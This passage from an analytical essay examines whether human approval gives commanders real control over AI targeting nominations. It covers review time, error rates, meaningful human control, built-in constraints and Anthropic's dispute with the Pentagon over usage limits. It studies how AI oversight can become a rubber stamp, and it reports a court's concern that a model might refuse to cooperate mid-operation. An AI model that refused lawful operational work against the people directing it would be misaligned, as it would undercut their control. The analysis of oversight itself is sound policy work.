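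The comparison leaves out some of what a staff does. A commander can ask the captain why the truck looks like a rocket launcher, hear that he is unsure, and find out what else he considered. A vision model produces a label and a score, and the score may not show that the model's training images contained no trucks of this type. The captain can also refuse to pass on a nomination he thinks is unlawful, so replacing him with software removes a person who could have stopped the strike.

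Two analysts who check a picture separately can also catch some of each other's mistakes, as can the two people who must confirm a face match under the EU AI Act. Running one model twice on the same picture adds almost nothing, because it will usually give the same answer. If the model confuses water tankers with launchers, it may do so in every district where the force uses it.

Defenders have good replies to this objection. Human sources lie, and analysts can sound certain when they are wrong. Commanders have long relied on radars and databases that they can't question either. In Maven, analysts check the model's labels, and a commander can still question the analysts. Engineers can also measure how often a model errs by testing it on thousands of images with known answers, while officers are rarely tested this way. Once engineers find the model's confusion about water tankers, they can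 correct it everywhere the model is used.

These replies show that a machine filter does not differ in kind from a human one. Radar also filters information, and commanders did not lose control when they began to use it. But a commander has reasons to rely on her staff. She knows their record, can question them, and expects someone to object if a target nomination looks wrong. The comparison supports relying on software to the extent that she has similar reasons to rely on it. It gives little support to a process in which the remaining staff only forward what the software proposes. The public evidence on Maven's record is poor, because CSIS's account of the system contains no error rates.

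### Whether "a human decided" describes control

Defenders also point out that responsibility and the power to refuse stay with a person, who, unlike software, can be court-martialed. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that Congress was responding to a fear of legal and ethical exposure if autonomous systems kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". Requiring a commander's approval deals with that fear, even if the commander approves everything, because there is always someone to hold to account.

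Suppose a commander receives 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong, and approves 99 percent of them whether they are right or wrong. She approves 990 targets, of which 99 are wrong, so the share of wrong targets is 10 percent both before and after her review. She may have to answer for all 990 approvals, but her review did not make the average strike more accurate. The reviewer in the earlier example, with a catch rate of 60 percent, cut the same share to under 5 percent.

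Control therefore depends on whether the commander would probably have decided differently if the nomination had been wrong. Knowing that a human decided is not enough to establish this. It helps identify who may be held responsible for the strike, although the law has its own tests for responsibility.

A defender could reply that responsibility influences what commanders do long before they approve a strike. An officer who expects to answer for civilian deaths has a reason to demand a second source, forbid strikes on certain kinds of building, or stop using a tool that has misled her. On this view, a commander exercises control through all of these decisions, and the final approval is only the last of them. The White House memorandum similarly defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action.

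This argument is much better than one that relies on the final approval alone, but it works only if commanders find out about errors and expect blame for failing to prevent them. If investigators consider it reasonable to rely on a system that the whole force uses, commanders face little personal risk in approving its nominations. A commander who rejects a correct nomination, however, may have to explain why a launcher escaped and fired on a town. Responsibility could then make commanders more likely to approve.

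### Wider checks and the cost of delay

AI could also let a commander check more than she can now. The April doctrine mentions using AI to corroborate target data by comparing it across several platforms. NDTV reports that some targeting experts hope for automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might show that the supposed weapons store on the farm is listed as a farm shop. A staff officer could hardly look this up for a thousand targets in a day.

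This is a strong reason to use AI in review, though agreement between sources proves little if they all copied the same outdated entry. Commanders may also use the time they save to attack more targets. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the 2025 US bombing campaign against Iran, said Central Command had built a system that could deal with more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. If the number of nominated targets grows faster than the number that people and software can check properly, each may get less scrutiny even though the tools are better.

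Defenders add that slow decisions also lead to deaths. While the staff wait for another drone pass, the truck by the shed may fire its rockets. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo of 28 September 2026 in which Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. The memo is about approving and fielding that equipment, not choosing targets, but the same reasoning applies to both. In the threshold rule, the lives saved by acting in time count towards B, the benefit of acting rightly.

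The size of that benefit depends on the target. A drone flying towards a barracks leaves only seconds to respond, while a building that has stood for ten years can usually wait another hour. Directive 3000.09 already waives the senior review for autonomous systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they engage only objects such as missiles, not people. A commander should also act quickly against a fixed building when there is evidence that it holds missiles the enemy will fire that night, but such cases do not justify speed as a general policy.

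### Training and knowledge of errors

Training might correct reviewers who trust software too much or too little. A commander who knows that a model often confuses water tankers with launchers can doubt those identifications and still rely on the model for others. The June memorandum gave officials 120 days to set up an AI curriculum for national security staff that covers what the systems can and can't do.

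The physicians in Pakistan scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained errors, even after 20 hours of training. Soldiers might do better if they practise for months with the system they will use. An experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy, is closer to their situation.

Training also depends on someone knowing when the system errs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, KJZZ reports. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 "Responsible AI" tenets. The division that helps teach those tenets was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

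The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Defenders could fairly say that the Pentagon can fix these faults by hiring more people and keeping better records. If so, they are making a narrower claim, that the commander's decision is enough when she has a tested system, knows its errors, and has time and a staff free to object. Directive 3000.09 imposes some of these conditions on weapons. The tenets call for monitoring and verification of AI more widely, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, points out that they come from a memo, not a department instruction.

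## The view that approval without time or information is not control

Critics of the Pentagon's position can accept that a commander's review has some value under good conditions. They object that armed forces describe her approval as control even when she lacks time, information or the freedom to refuse, because in their view she could then approve every strike without controlling any of them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several human rights organisations hold versions of this view, as do researchers such as Ingvild Bode, who leads the AutoNorms project at the University of Southern Denmark. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful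 Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) applies the argument specifically to decision support. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) goes furthest, calling on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

The argument is strongest in an extreme case. Suppose a commander has 30 seconds to approve or reject a strike, using a file that contains only a map position, the label "rocket launcher" and a confidence score. If the model has mislabelled a water tanker, the file looks the same as it would for a real launcher. However conscientious she is, nothing in the file can help her tell the two apart.

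Her catch rate must then equal her false veto rate, apart from luck. Suppose 10 of 100 nominations are wrong, and she rejects 30 of the 100 because she feels uneasy. On average, 7 of the 70 targets she approves will be wrong, so the share of wrong targets stays at 10 percent, as it did for the commander who approved 99 percent of nominations. Frequent refusals therefore do not show that she has control. For that, she would need both more information and time to examine it.

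In practice, files usually contain more than this, so reviewers usually have some control. The catch rate minus the false veto rate is a rough measure of that control. It is zero for this commander and 50 percentage points for the earlier reviewer who caught 60 percent of wrong nominations and rejected 10 percent of correct ones.

Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the ICRC, asked at a 2023 panel in The Hague whether users have time to deliberate on an output and the information they need to make the judgements the law demands (Woodcock, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, 2023). Without these, the human could become a spectator or a "rubber stamp". Davison also noted that software that detects the shape of a tank does not establish whether attacking that tank at that moment is lawful.

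Language models can also make a file misleading. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a model makes up part of an intelligence assessment, the assessment feeds into a targeting recommendation, and someone approves the recommendation in seconds.

### The origins of meaningful human control

The British advocacy group Article 36 began using the phrase "meaningful human control" around 2013, in the debate over autonomous weapons. A government could meet a demand for "a human in the loop" by employing someone to press a button whenever a light came on. According to Amoroso and colleagues, the group argues that who presses the button matters less than whether that person can interpret the information behind the decision.

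The phrase "meaningful human control" does not specify what makes control meaningful. In 2018 the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing, which they adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked what the equivalent would be when the process includes machines.

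Tracking requires the system, which includes the people as well as the software, to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against acting and to the facts those reasons concern. In the case of the truck parked beside the farm shed, the reasons include stopping the rocket fire and sparing the farm workers. If the workers walk into the shed, the process should produce a different result, such as a delay, a smaller weapon or no strike. A process that would lead to the same strike whether or not the workers were inside fails the tracking condition, even if the commander cares a great deal about them.

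Her attention at the moment of approval is only one way to satisfy this condition. Software that holds back any nomination near an occupied building might also satisfy it, provided it can identify occupied buildings. Someone also has to decide which reasons are "relevant", because software designed to meet a command's wish for as many targets as possible could respond perfectly to that wish. In targeting, the law of war provides at least a minimum set of relevant reasons.

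Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. Suppose the engineers know their model confuses water tankers with launchers, but not that a unit is using it in a district full of farms. The commander knows she will answer for the strike, but nobody has told her about the tankers. Nobody in this case has both kinds of understanding, so her signature does not satisfy the condition. Defenders of the commander's decision emphasise that there is always someone to hold to account, but tracing also requires that this person could have known what they were approving.

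A targeting process can meet one condition without the other. If a commander fully understands the software's faults but approves everything to meet a quota, the outcome traces to her, but her decisions do not depend on the facts about each target. Conversely, an automatic hold on strikes near occupied buildings could work well even if nobody now serving understands how it does so.

Poor records make tracing hard to verify. Hehir writes that when the US department was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. The commanders may still have understood their tools, but an investigator who cannot establish whether software contributed to a target nomination has little chance of finding out whether they did.

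### The extension to decision support

Amoroso and colleagues argue that decision support needs such a standard even though a human always makes the final decision. They distinguish three roles that humans should play in the use of weapons: catching failures, bearing responsibility, and acting as moral agents in decisions about life and death. The first role is the most important for decision support, and a person can be present without being able to perform it.

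They build their standard on the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". It requires that people can assess whether a weapon's operation is limited to legitimate military targets and can intervene when necessary. This implies limits on how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates. The danger with decision support is different, since the software does not fire but influences what the commander believes. Under the "extended" standard, she must therefore be able to:

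- assess whether the system's inferences are true;
- form a considered, well-informed judgement about its recommendations;
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them;
- filter the information and advice it provides.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that a shortage of time threatens human control, and they describe two scenarios. In the first, nuclear early warning, the shortage is inherent because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to decide. But if the software raises the alarm two minutes sooner and officers need five extra minutes to check it, leaders have three minutes less.

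Officers cannot skip the check just because the software is accurate on average. A system that assesses its sensors every minute and raises a false alarm only once in 100,000 assessments would still produce about five false alarms a year, and a single one could start a nuclear war. Average accuracy does not show whether today's alarm is false. Machine learning systems can also make mistakes that a person looking at the same scene would not, and their output often comes without reasons an officer could examine.

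This argument shows only that AI might not save time. Officers also have to check alarms from existing radars and satellites, so the argument depends on whether AI alarms take longer to check. Amoroso and colleagues give good reasons to expect that they do, but no measurements. AI that helped officers compare independent sensors might even shorten the check.

In the second scenario, the military itself creates the shortage of time. Software nominates targets faster than people can review them, and superiors push the reviewers to keep up instead of slowing the software. Anonymous sources described Israeli targeting in Gaza to journalists in this way.

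Reviewers in a hurry also find it harder to resist the software's proposal. Amoroso and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who held that people tend to build the best story they can from the information in front of them and ignore what is missing. A reviewer sees the nomination on the screen but may not see the reasons against it if they are in a database that nobody has opened. The nomination can also act as an anchor, keeping later judgements close to it. These are plausible explanations for automation bias, but experiments are needed to show how strongly they affect military reviewers.

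The paper proposes three remedies. Designers should build interfaces that suit human limits and slow down the most serious decisions. Commands should specify who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training should teach "reflective skepticism" about the system's advice, not just how to operate it. Ideally a treaty would require these measures, but according to the paper, national military manuals may be the best available option for now.

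### The September 2026 hearing

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice of the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, includes decision-support systems in its subject and mentions "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions".

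Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, addressed review most directly. She spoke about the approval button and about one person supervising several systems. The number of systems matters because a reviewer may have enough time for any one nomination but not for all of them.

Amanda Klasing testified to the commission for Amnesty International USA. The commission also had the joint statement that Amnesty International published in June. Its signatories argue that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Better review would not meet their demand to halt supply, since an armed force with excellent reviewers would still be using AI in its kill chain.

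Deborah Brown, who works on technology and human rights, represented Human Rights Watch. The organisation has campaigned for more than a decade against removing meaningful human control from decisions about force, and its June briefing extends that concern to AI in targeting decisions generally. The other two witnesses were Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

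The written record included a 2025 ICRC submission on military AI, an investigation of Israel's Lavender system, and a New York Times report titled "A Drone Killed Three Ukrainians. It Was Guided Entirely by A.I." The Times report concerns a machine acting without a human decision, so it is little evidence of whether a commander who does decide has control.

### Tests of whether a review is real

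These arguments suggest four tests of whether a reviewer has control:

- She has a minimum time for each nomination.
- She can see the evidence behind it.
- She has a real option to refuse.
- She supervises only a limited number of systems.

A minimum time is the easiest of these to write into an order. Davison asked the panel in The Hague whether the law of war in effect sets a speed limit, because people need time to apply it. But no single figure would suit every target, and Amoroso and colleagues do not propose one. A minimum is also easy to meet formally, since an officer can look at the same uninformative file for longer.

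Access to evidence deals with that problem, especially if some of it comes from a source independent of the software. Davison recommended this kind of cross-checking. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, told the same panel that people can catch errors more easily when software identifies objects in satellite images than when it selects actions. A reviewer can see a tanker in the image, but a recommended strike combines many judgements that are hidden from her.

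However, Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Dutch research organisation TNO, who studies how soldiers work with machines, warned that users may not have time to consider a long explanation. Woodcock reports that he suggested the software could briefly set out the advantages and disadvantages of several options. That would give the user more to question than only the highest-scoring recommendation.

Whether reviewers are really free to refuse a nomination depends mostly on their superiors. Amoroso and colleagues cite a remark by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that a person who overrides a system "will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong". A command can reduce this pressure to approve by letting reviewers send nominations back without penalty and by no longer judging them on how many they approve. Counting refusals is a poor way to check whether reviewers are free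 to refuse, because a low count may mean that they are afraid or that most of the nominations are correct.

The limit on how many systems one reviewer supervises prevents a command from evading the minimum review time. Suppose the rule is five minutes for each nomination, and each system sends one every ten minutes. A reviewer can keep up with one system, but with four she has only two and a half minutes for each nomination. She must then break the rule, let a queue build up, or get help. The limit should therefore depend on how many nominations the systems produce and how hard they are to check, as well as on the number of systems.

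### Objections to the standard

Critics of meaningful human control say it is too vague to apply. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, argued in The Hague that the concept tends to reduce control to a yes-or-no question, as if designers could guarantee it by meeting a list of conditions. In practice, how a person works with a decision-support system depends on the situation, including whether they have one, three or five hours to decide.

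Critics can object that requiring enough time and information is a vague standard, but the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is at least as vague. Courts also apply many imprecise legal standards, such as reasonable care. Supporters can treat control as a matter of degree and propose a minimum for each class of target. But until a government adopts such minimums, almost any force can claim to meet the standard, so the objection remains serious.

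Another objection is that no human decision would satisfy the standard. An artillery officer who fires at coordinates radioed by an observer can't see the target. Klonowska adds that people who use these systems do not judge independently, because nobody can separate the machine's influence on a decision from the human's.

Amoroso and colleagues require only that a commander be "in a position to assess" the inferences. Requiring her to verify every one personally and free of influence would rule out most military decisions. The artillery officer can meet their standard by radioing the observer to ask what he sees. Tracing likewise requires only one person with the right understanding, not a whole chain of them.

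Urgent cases, such as a ship under missile attack, are harder because a fixed requirement for considered judgement would forbid the crew to defend itself. The standard could be lower when the shortage of time is inherent, as when an incoming missile sets the deadline, but not when it is self-made, as when a superior's target quota does. Some cases will fall in between, because a force may set itself a fast pace to keep up with an enemy.

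The most difficult objection is that the standard could protect slow, inaccurate practice. Klonowska thinks the idea of control assumes that humans are superior to machines, and in some tasks they are not. Suppose human analysts produce 100 nominations, and 20 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 10 percent of the correct ones. She approves 80 targets, and 8 of them, or 10 percent, are wrong. If software produces 100 nominations with only 5 wrong and a commander approves them all without looking, 5 percent of the targets are wrong. A rule that allowed the first process and banned the second would double the share of wrong targets.

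Supporters can answer that a force could keep both the better software and the careful reviewer. If she caught wrong targets and vetoed lawful ones at the same rates as before, 2 wrong targets would remain among about 88 approvals, or just over 2 percent. Her review would take time and reject nine or ten lawful targets. The number of wrong targets matters as well as their share of approvals. If faster software leads the force to approve 1,000 nominations instead of 100, an error rate of 5 percent means 50 wrong targets, compared with 8 from the slow process.

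The objection also depends on the error rates of the software and the staff it replaces, which a force would have to measure under wartime conditions. Klonowska asked the panel what a system's accuracy should be compared with, "a human with a gun, or something else?" Without both error rates, a commander cannot know that approving the software's nominations unread is the safer choice.

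## The view that control must be built in before the decision

Some argue that engineers and officials settle most of what a commander can decide before a file reaches her. They choose which objects the model searches for, the confidence level required to nominate one as a target, which databases the model draws on and how it ranks the queue. On this view, the Pentagon and its critics are both wrong to concentrate on the commander who approves the strike.

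These choices, such as where to set a confidence threshold, can change how many errors get past a reviewer. Suppose a vision model nominates a vehicle when it is more than 90 percent confident that the vehicle is a rocket launcher, and this produces 100 nominations, 5 of them wrong. An engineer then lowers the threshold to 70 percent, and the model produces 160 nominations, 25 of them wrong. The change finds 40 more real launchers but adds 20 wrong nominations. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of wrong nominations would let 2 through at the higher threshold and 10 at the lower one. To let only 2 through at the lower threshold, she would have to catch 92 percent.

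Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain armed forces may use AI. Limits therefore have to come from doctrine, software design or contracts. Supporters of built-in control disagree about which of these matters most and how much human approval should remain.

### Why late override is a weak safeguard

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a last-minute human check works worst where the stakes are highest. Operators in combat have little time and poor information, and they often cannot undo a mistake, whereas a city that runs its traffic lights with software can see an error and correct it.

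Santoro gives the example of a soldier who sees a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one but provided few other details. The soldier has to judge by the van's movements, the timing and anything unusual for the area. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for an override.

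This leaves out information that the soldier has and the software lacks, such as a radio call from a patrol that has just searched the van. Santoro allows for this in his conclusion, where he rejects override as the main safeguard only for an operator under extreme time pressure "with no more information than the system itself possesses". He and the critics of hurried approval agree that override can't be the main safeguard when a commander has only 30 seconds and a label, but Santoro would put the effort into the system that produced the label.

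Santoro also argues that no operator should decide how to balance missed threats against wrong strikes. An operator who did so would be setting H and B in the threshold rule. If one reviewer rejects anything below 95 percent confidence and another rejects anything below 70 percent, the same truck may be spared on the morning shift and struck on the evening one. Santoro wants senior leaders to fix the balance in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, and to answer for it.

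Under this scheme, operators would still watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a pattern of engagements that drifts from what its designers expected. An operator who cannot tell which truck is a water tanker may still notice that launcher nominations in a farming district have doubled overnight, and can suspend the model there. This is a useful check that approving single targets does not provide. But if the model has confused tankers with launchers since its first day, operators will see no sudden change.

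The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, gives another reason to distrust late override. Developers test a weapon with trained operators, and if the two together are not accurate enough, they change the display or the training as well as the code. In her hypothetical case, testers keep distrusting a correct identification because something beside the target looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading object from the display, and the testers then correctly accept the identification. This improves accuracy, but it leaves operators with less information for deciding when to refuse, and they may not see a real school bus beside a target.

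### When approval makes a system less safe

Davidovic argues, more radically, that whether a system works better with a person approving each target is a question of fact, and that safety cannot justify requiring approval where the system works better without it. Her examples include ship defences that must react faster than people can, and groups of drones that share information and change course together. She accepts that a person should approve each target where this improves the results.

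The argument is sound if safety is the only reason for approval, but whether the process "works better" with a reviewer depends on a value judgement. If 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly vetoes 10 percent of the lawful ones prevents 12 wrong strikes and blocks 98 lawful ones. The process works better with her only if one wrong strike is worse than losing about eight lawful ones. Testing can measure the error rates, but someone still has to decide how many lost lawful strikes are as bad as one wrong strike.

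People who want human approval for reasons of dignity or responsibility can reject the argument altogether. Davidovic replies that she sees no significant moral difference between an operator who picks one target and one who draws a box on a map and defines the targets within it, provided both rely on equally good evidence. That condition is hard to meet, because an operator who picks one target can see that its crew has just raised a white flag, while a definition written an hour earlier covers surrender only if its author thought of it.

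Removing the approval step from decision-support software would also turn the system into an autonomous weapon if the software's choice then led directly to an attack. The argument is therefore little help in deciding how to run a system that keeps its approver, but it does show that a force should measure what the approver contributes before calling her a safeguard.

### Commander's intent in software

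The US Navy has used a form of prior control since the 1970s. Its Aegis system can track and engage more than 100 threats to a ship at once. Before an attack, the commander selects "doctrines" that set how the system treats each kind of threat, and chooses among four levels of autonomy. Davidovic describes this as translating the commander's intent into the system's behaviour without requiring the commander to make every decision.

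Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University would extend the idea to AI in general. Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) sets out their proposal, SYNTHComm. They argue that a final approval comes too late, because the software has already positioned forces and ranked targets, and that approving every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. They want designers to translate the commander's intent into constraints, weights and modes of control that change with the situation. For the district with the rocket fire, a constraint might forbid nominations within 200 metres of an occupied building, a weight might rank launchers above supply trucks, and a mode might send every nomination to a person once truce talks begin.

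Annett and Giordano model this mathematically by treating the system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where the frequency f represents how quickly a part of the behaviour changes. Lasting elements, such as the mission's objectives and policy limits, are at low frequencies, while quick reactions to local conditions are at high frequencies. A weighting function, W(f), determines how strongly each part comes through, and applying it to A(f) gives S(f), the system's actual behaviour. A stereo equaliser does something similar when it turns down the treble and leaves the bass unchanged.

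So far this is closer to an analogy than a method. An audio engineer can measure frequencies in a recording, but Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of an instruction to spare farm workers. They report no test, and the caption to their diagram defines S(f) differently, as "supervisory constraints". The analogy could also mislead designers about what to suppress. When the farm workers walk into the shed, the change is sudden and local, so the response to it counts as high-frequency, yet that response ought to stop the strike. SYNTHComm allows designers to amplify some quick reactions and damp others, but they would have to know in advance which ones, because they could not tell from the frequency.

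The more practical part of the proposal makes a commander responsible for how she configures the system as well as for individual decisions. The proposal does not necessarily eliminate human approval. A companion essay from the university's Institute for National Strategic Studies includes mandatory human-in-the-loop checks in the model and warns against passive oversight.

### Judgements that stay with people

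An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online national-security magazine, urges allied governments to agree on which judgements should remain human before they fully integrate AI into targeting. British doctrine already separates two questions. A legal adviser says whether a strike would comply with international law ("could we?"), and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise ("should we?").

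The article's hypothetical target is an enemy commander in a compound in a crowded area. He is responsible for many coalition deaths, and a strike would be lawful. But the compound is near an important cultural site, and he is talking to a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire. He is about to leave for an unknown destination. The article argues that no algorithm can settle this case, because someone has to weigh values that have no common scale and accept responsibility for the result.

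Santoro would probably agree that leaders should weigh such values, but he wants them to do most of this beforehand. The two positions are compatible if the rule set in advance specifies who decides. Targeting software could refer hard cases to a senior commander, as a bank's software does with doubtful payments. But the software would have to recognise a hard case, and secret ceasefire talks will not appear in a targeting database. Governments would do better to have people decide on whole categories of target, such as all senior leaders, than to rely on software to find the exceptions.

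*War on the Rocks* also proposes using AI as a "red team" to test each targeting recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria while there is still time to change it. This could help a reviewer who would otherwise see only the case for striking, if the red-team AI does not rely on the same data as the system that made the recommendation.

### A rule about old images

Old imagery is a suspected factor in the Minab school strike. To guard against it, a force could rely on commanders' attention and tell them to check the date of every image. Or it could set a rule in advance by programming the software to block the nomination of any building whose newest image is more than 30 days old until someone obtains a new one.

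Suppose that 50 of 1,000 nominations rely on images older than that, and 10 of the 50 are wrong because the building's use has changed. Suppose also that a busy commander notices the old date in 60 percent of the 50 files and sends those back.

| | Commander asked to notice | Rule that blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations held for a new image | 30 | 50 |
| Wrong nominations held | 6 | 10 |
| Wrong nominations let through | 4 | 0 |
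| Correct nominations delayed | 24 | 40 |

The rule prevents four more wrong strikes and delays 16 more lawful ones. That is usually worthwhile when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. The rule also works as well on the thousandth file as on the first. Burak Oktenli, who proposes similar built-in limits for autonomous systems, values them because a procurement office can require them, testers can try them out and investigators can read the record afterwards, none of which is easy to do with a commander's attention.

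But the rule checks only the date of the image. If another 20 nominations have recent images but are wrong for other reasons, all 20 pass. Age is also an imperfect sign of error, since a month-old picture of a runway is probably still accurate and an hour-old picture of a truck may not be. The force would need different age limits for different targets.

A fault in the rule would also affect every file. If the software reads an image's upload date instead of the date a satellite took it, an old photograph uploaded this morning counts as new. The rule could then pass all 10 wrong nominations, and a commander who believes the software has checked the date may stop checking it. Testers could find this fault by feeding in images whose dates they know, if someone thinks to run that test.

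### Limits set by a supplier

A supplier can also set limits in advance. The main example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes in detail in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions on its model Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

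In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that current models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. He did not object to intelligence analysis, operational planning, or the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses. The limits therefore allowed Claude to help find targets that a person then approved, but set no standard for that person's review.

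On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave it three days to comply, or he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company the same day. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March, under two laws.

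The Pentagon's argument is serious because elected governments are accountable for how they fight and a company is not. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, objects that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Under Secretary Emil Michael declared in the litigation that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, a company executive would have been deciding under time pressure, which prior limits are supposed to avoid. Anthropic maintains that its limits concerned broad areas of use and "not operational decision-making". The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other restriction on operations.

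A developer knows a good deal about how its model fails. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of Claude's behaviour, not from doubts about the Pentagon's competence. But the limits were a weak means of control because they existed only in the contract. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. The company might therefore never have known if a unit had broken the terms.

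The courts have ruled differently under the two laws. On 27 August, the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process, though it left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority considered it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The majority also held, over the dissenting judge's disagreement, that this law did not require malicious intent.

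The majority also relied on the developer's influence before delivery. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, but as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. Any company that trains a model has this influence, whether or not its contract contains restrictions, so removing the restrictions does not return all the earlier decisions to the armed forces.

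Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing. A win might not restore the contract, because Emil Michael has ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A customer that dislikes one supplier's limits can look for another,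 so such limits offer lasting protection only if the whole industry adopts them or the law requires them.

### Unforeseen cases, exceptions and shared blame

Rules set in advance cover only situations that somebody foresaw. A clinic may move into a former weapons store overnight, marked only by a painted sheet on the roof. Santoro answers that novelty is hard for people too, and that an operator under stress is unlikely to do better than a well-trained model. He may be right about guessing what the sheet means. But an operator can also realise that she does not understand the scene and wait, whereas a vision model may give it a confident score. Designers can program the software to hold anything unlike its training data for a person to examine, which would catch some of these cases. That person needs the time and information that critics of hurried approval ask for.

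Commands may also relax their rules in wartime. An official who changes the image limit from 30 days to 180 weakens the check on every later nomination, perhaps without the reviewers' knowledge. Supporters can reply that commanders who approve strikes face the same pressure, and that a thousand hurried approvals leave less evidence than one changed setting. A force could require a named senior officer to sign each change and give a reason, and restore the old limit automatically after 72 hours. This would make it harder to relax a rule quietly, though a senior officer who wants more targets could still renew the change every three days.

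Moving control earlier also spreads responsibility among engineers, testers, buyers and commanders, each of whom can blame the others. Santoro would hold all of them accountable in different degrees, as military justice already does when it distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing. An engineer who followed established protocols in good faith would be less accountable than one who ignored a known failure. Another essay from the Institute for National Strategic Studies divides the work more clearly. Architects write the system's basic logic, commanders set the mission's limits, and supervisors in the field can override its recommendations.

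Even so, a wrong strike can follow from a series of reasonable decisions, none of them bad enough to punish. An engineer might choose a defensible threshold, a tester might run the standard tests, and a commander might trust the system because it passed them. A force could reduce this problem by making one official responsible for each important setting. The official who lowered the launcher threshold from 90 to 70 percent, for example, would sign a forecast that the change would identify 40 more real launchers and produce 20 more wrong nominations. Investigators could later compare that forecast with the strikes.

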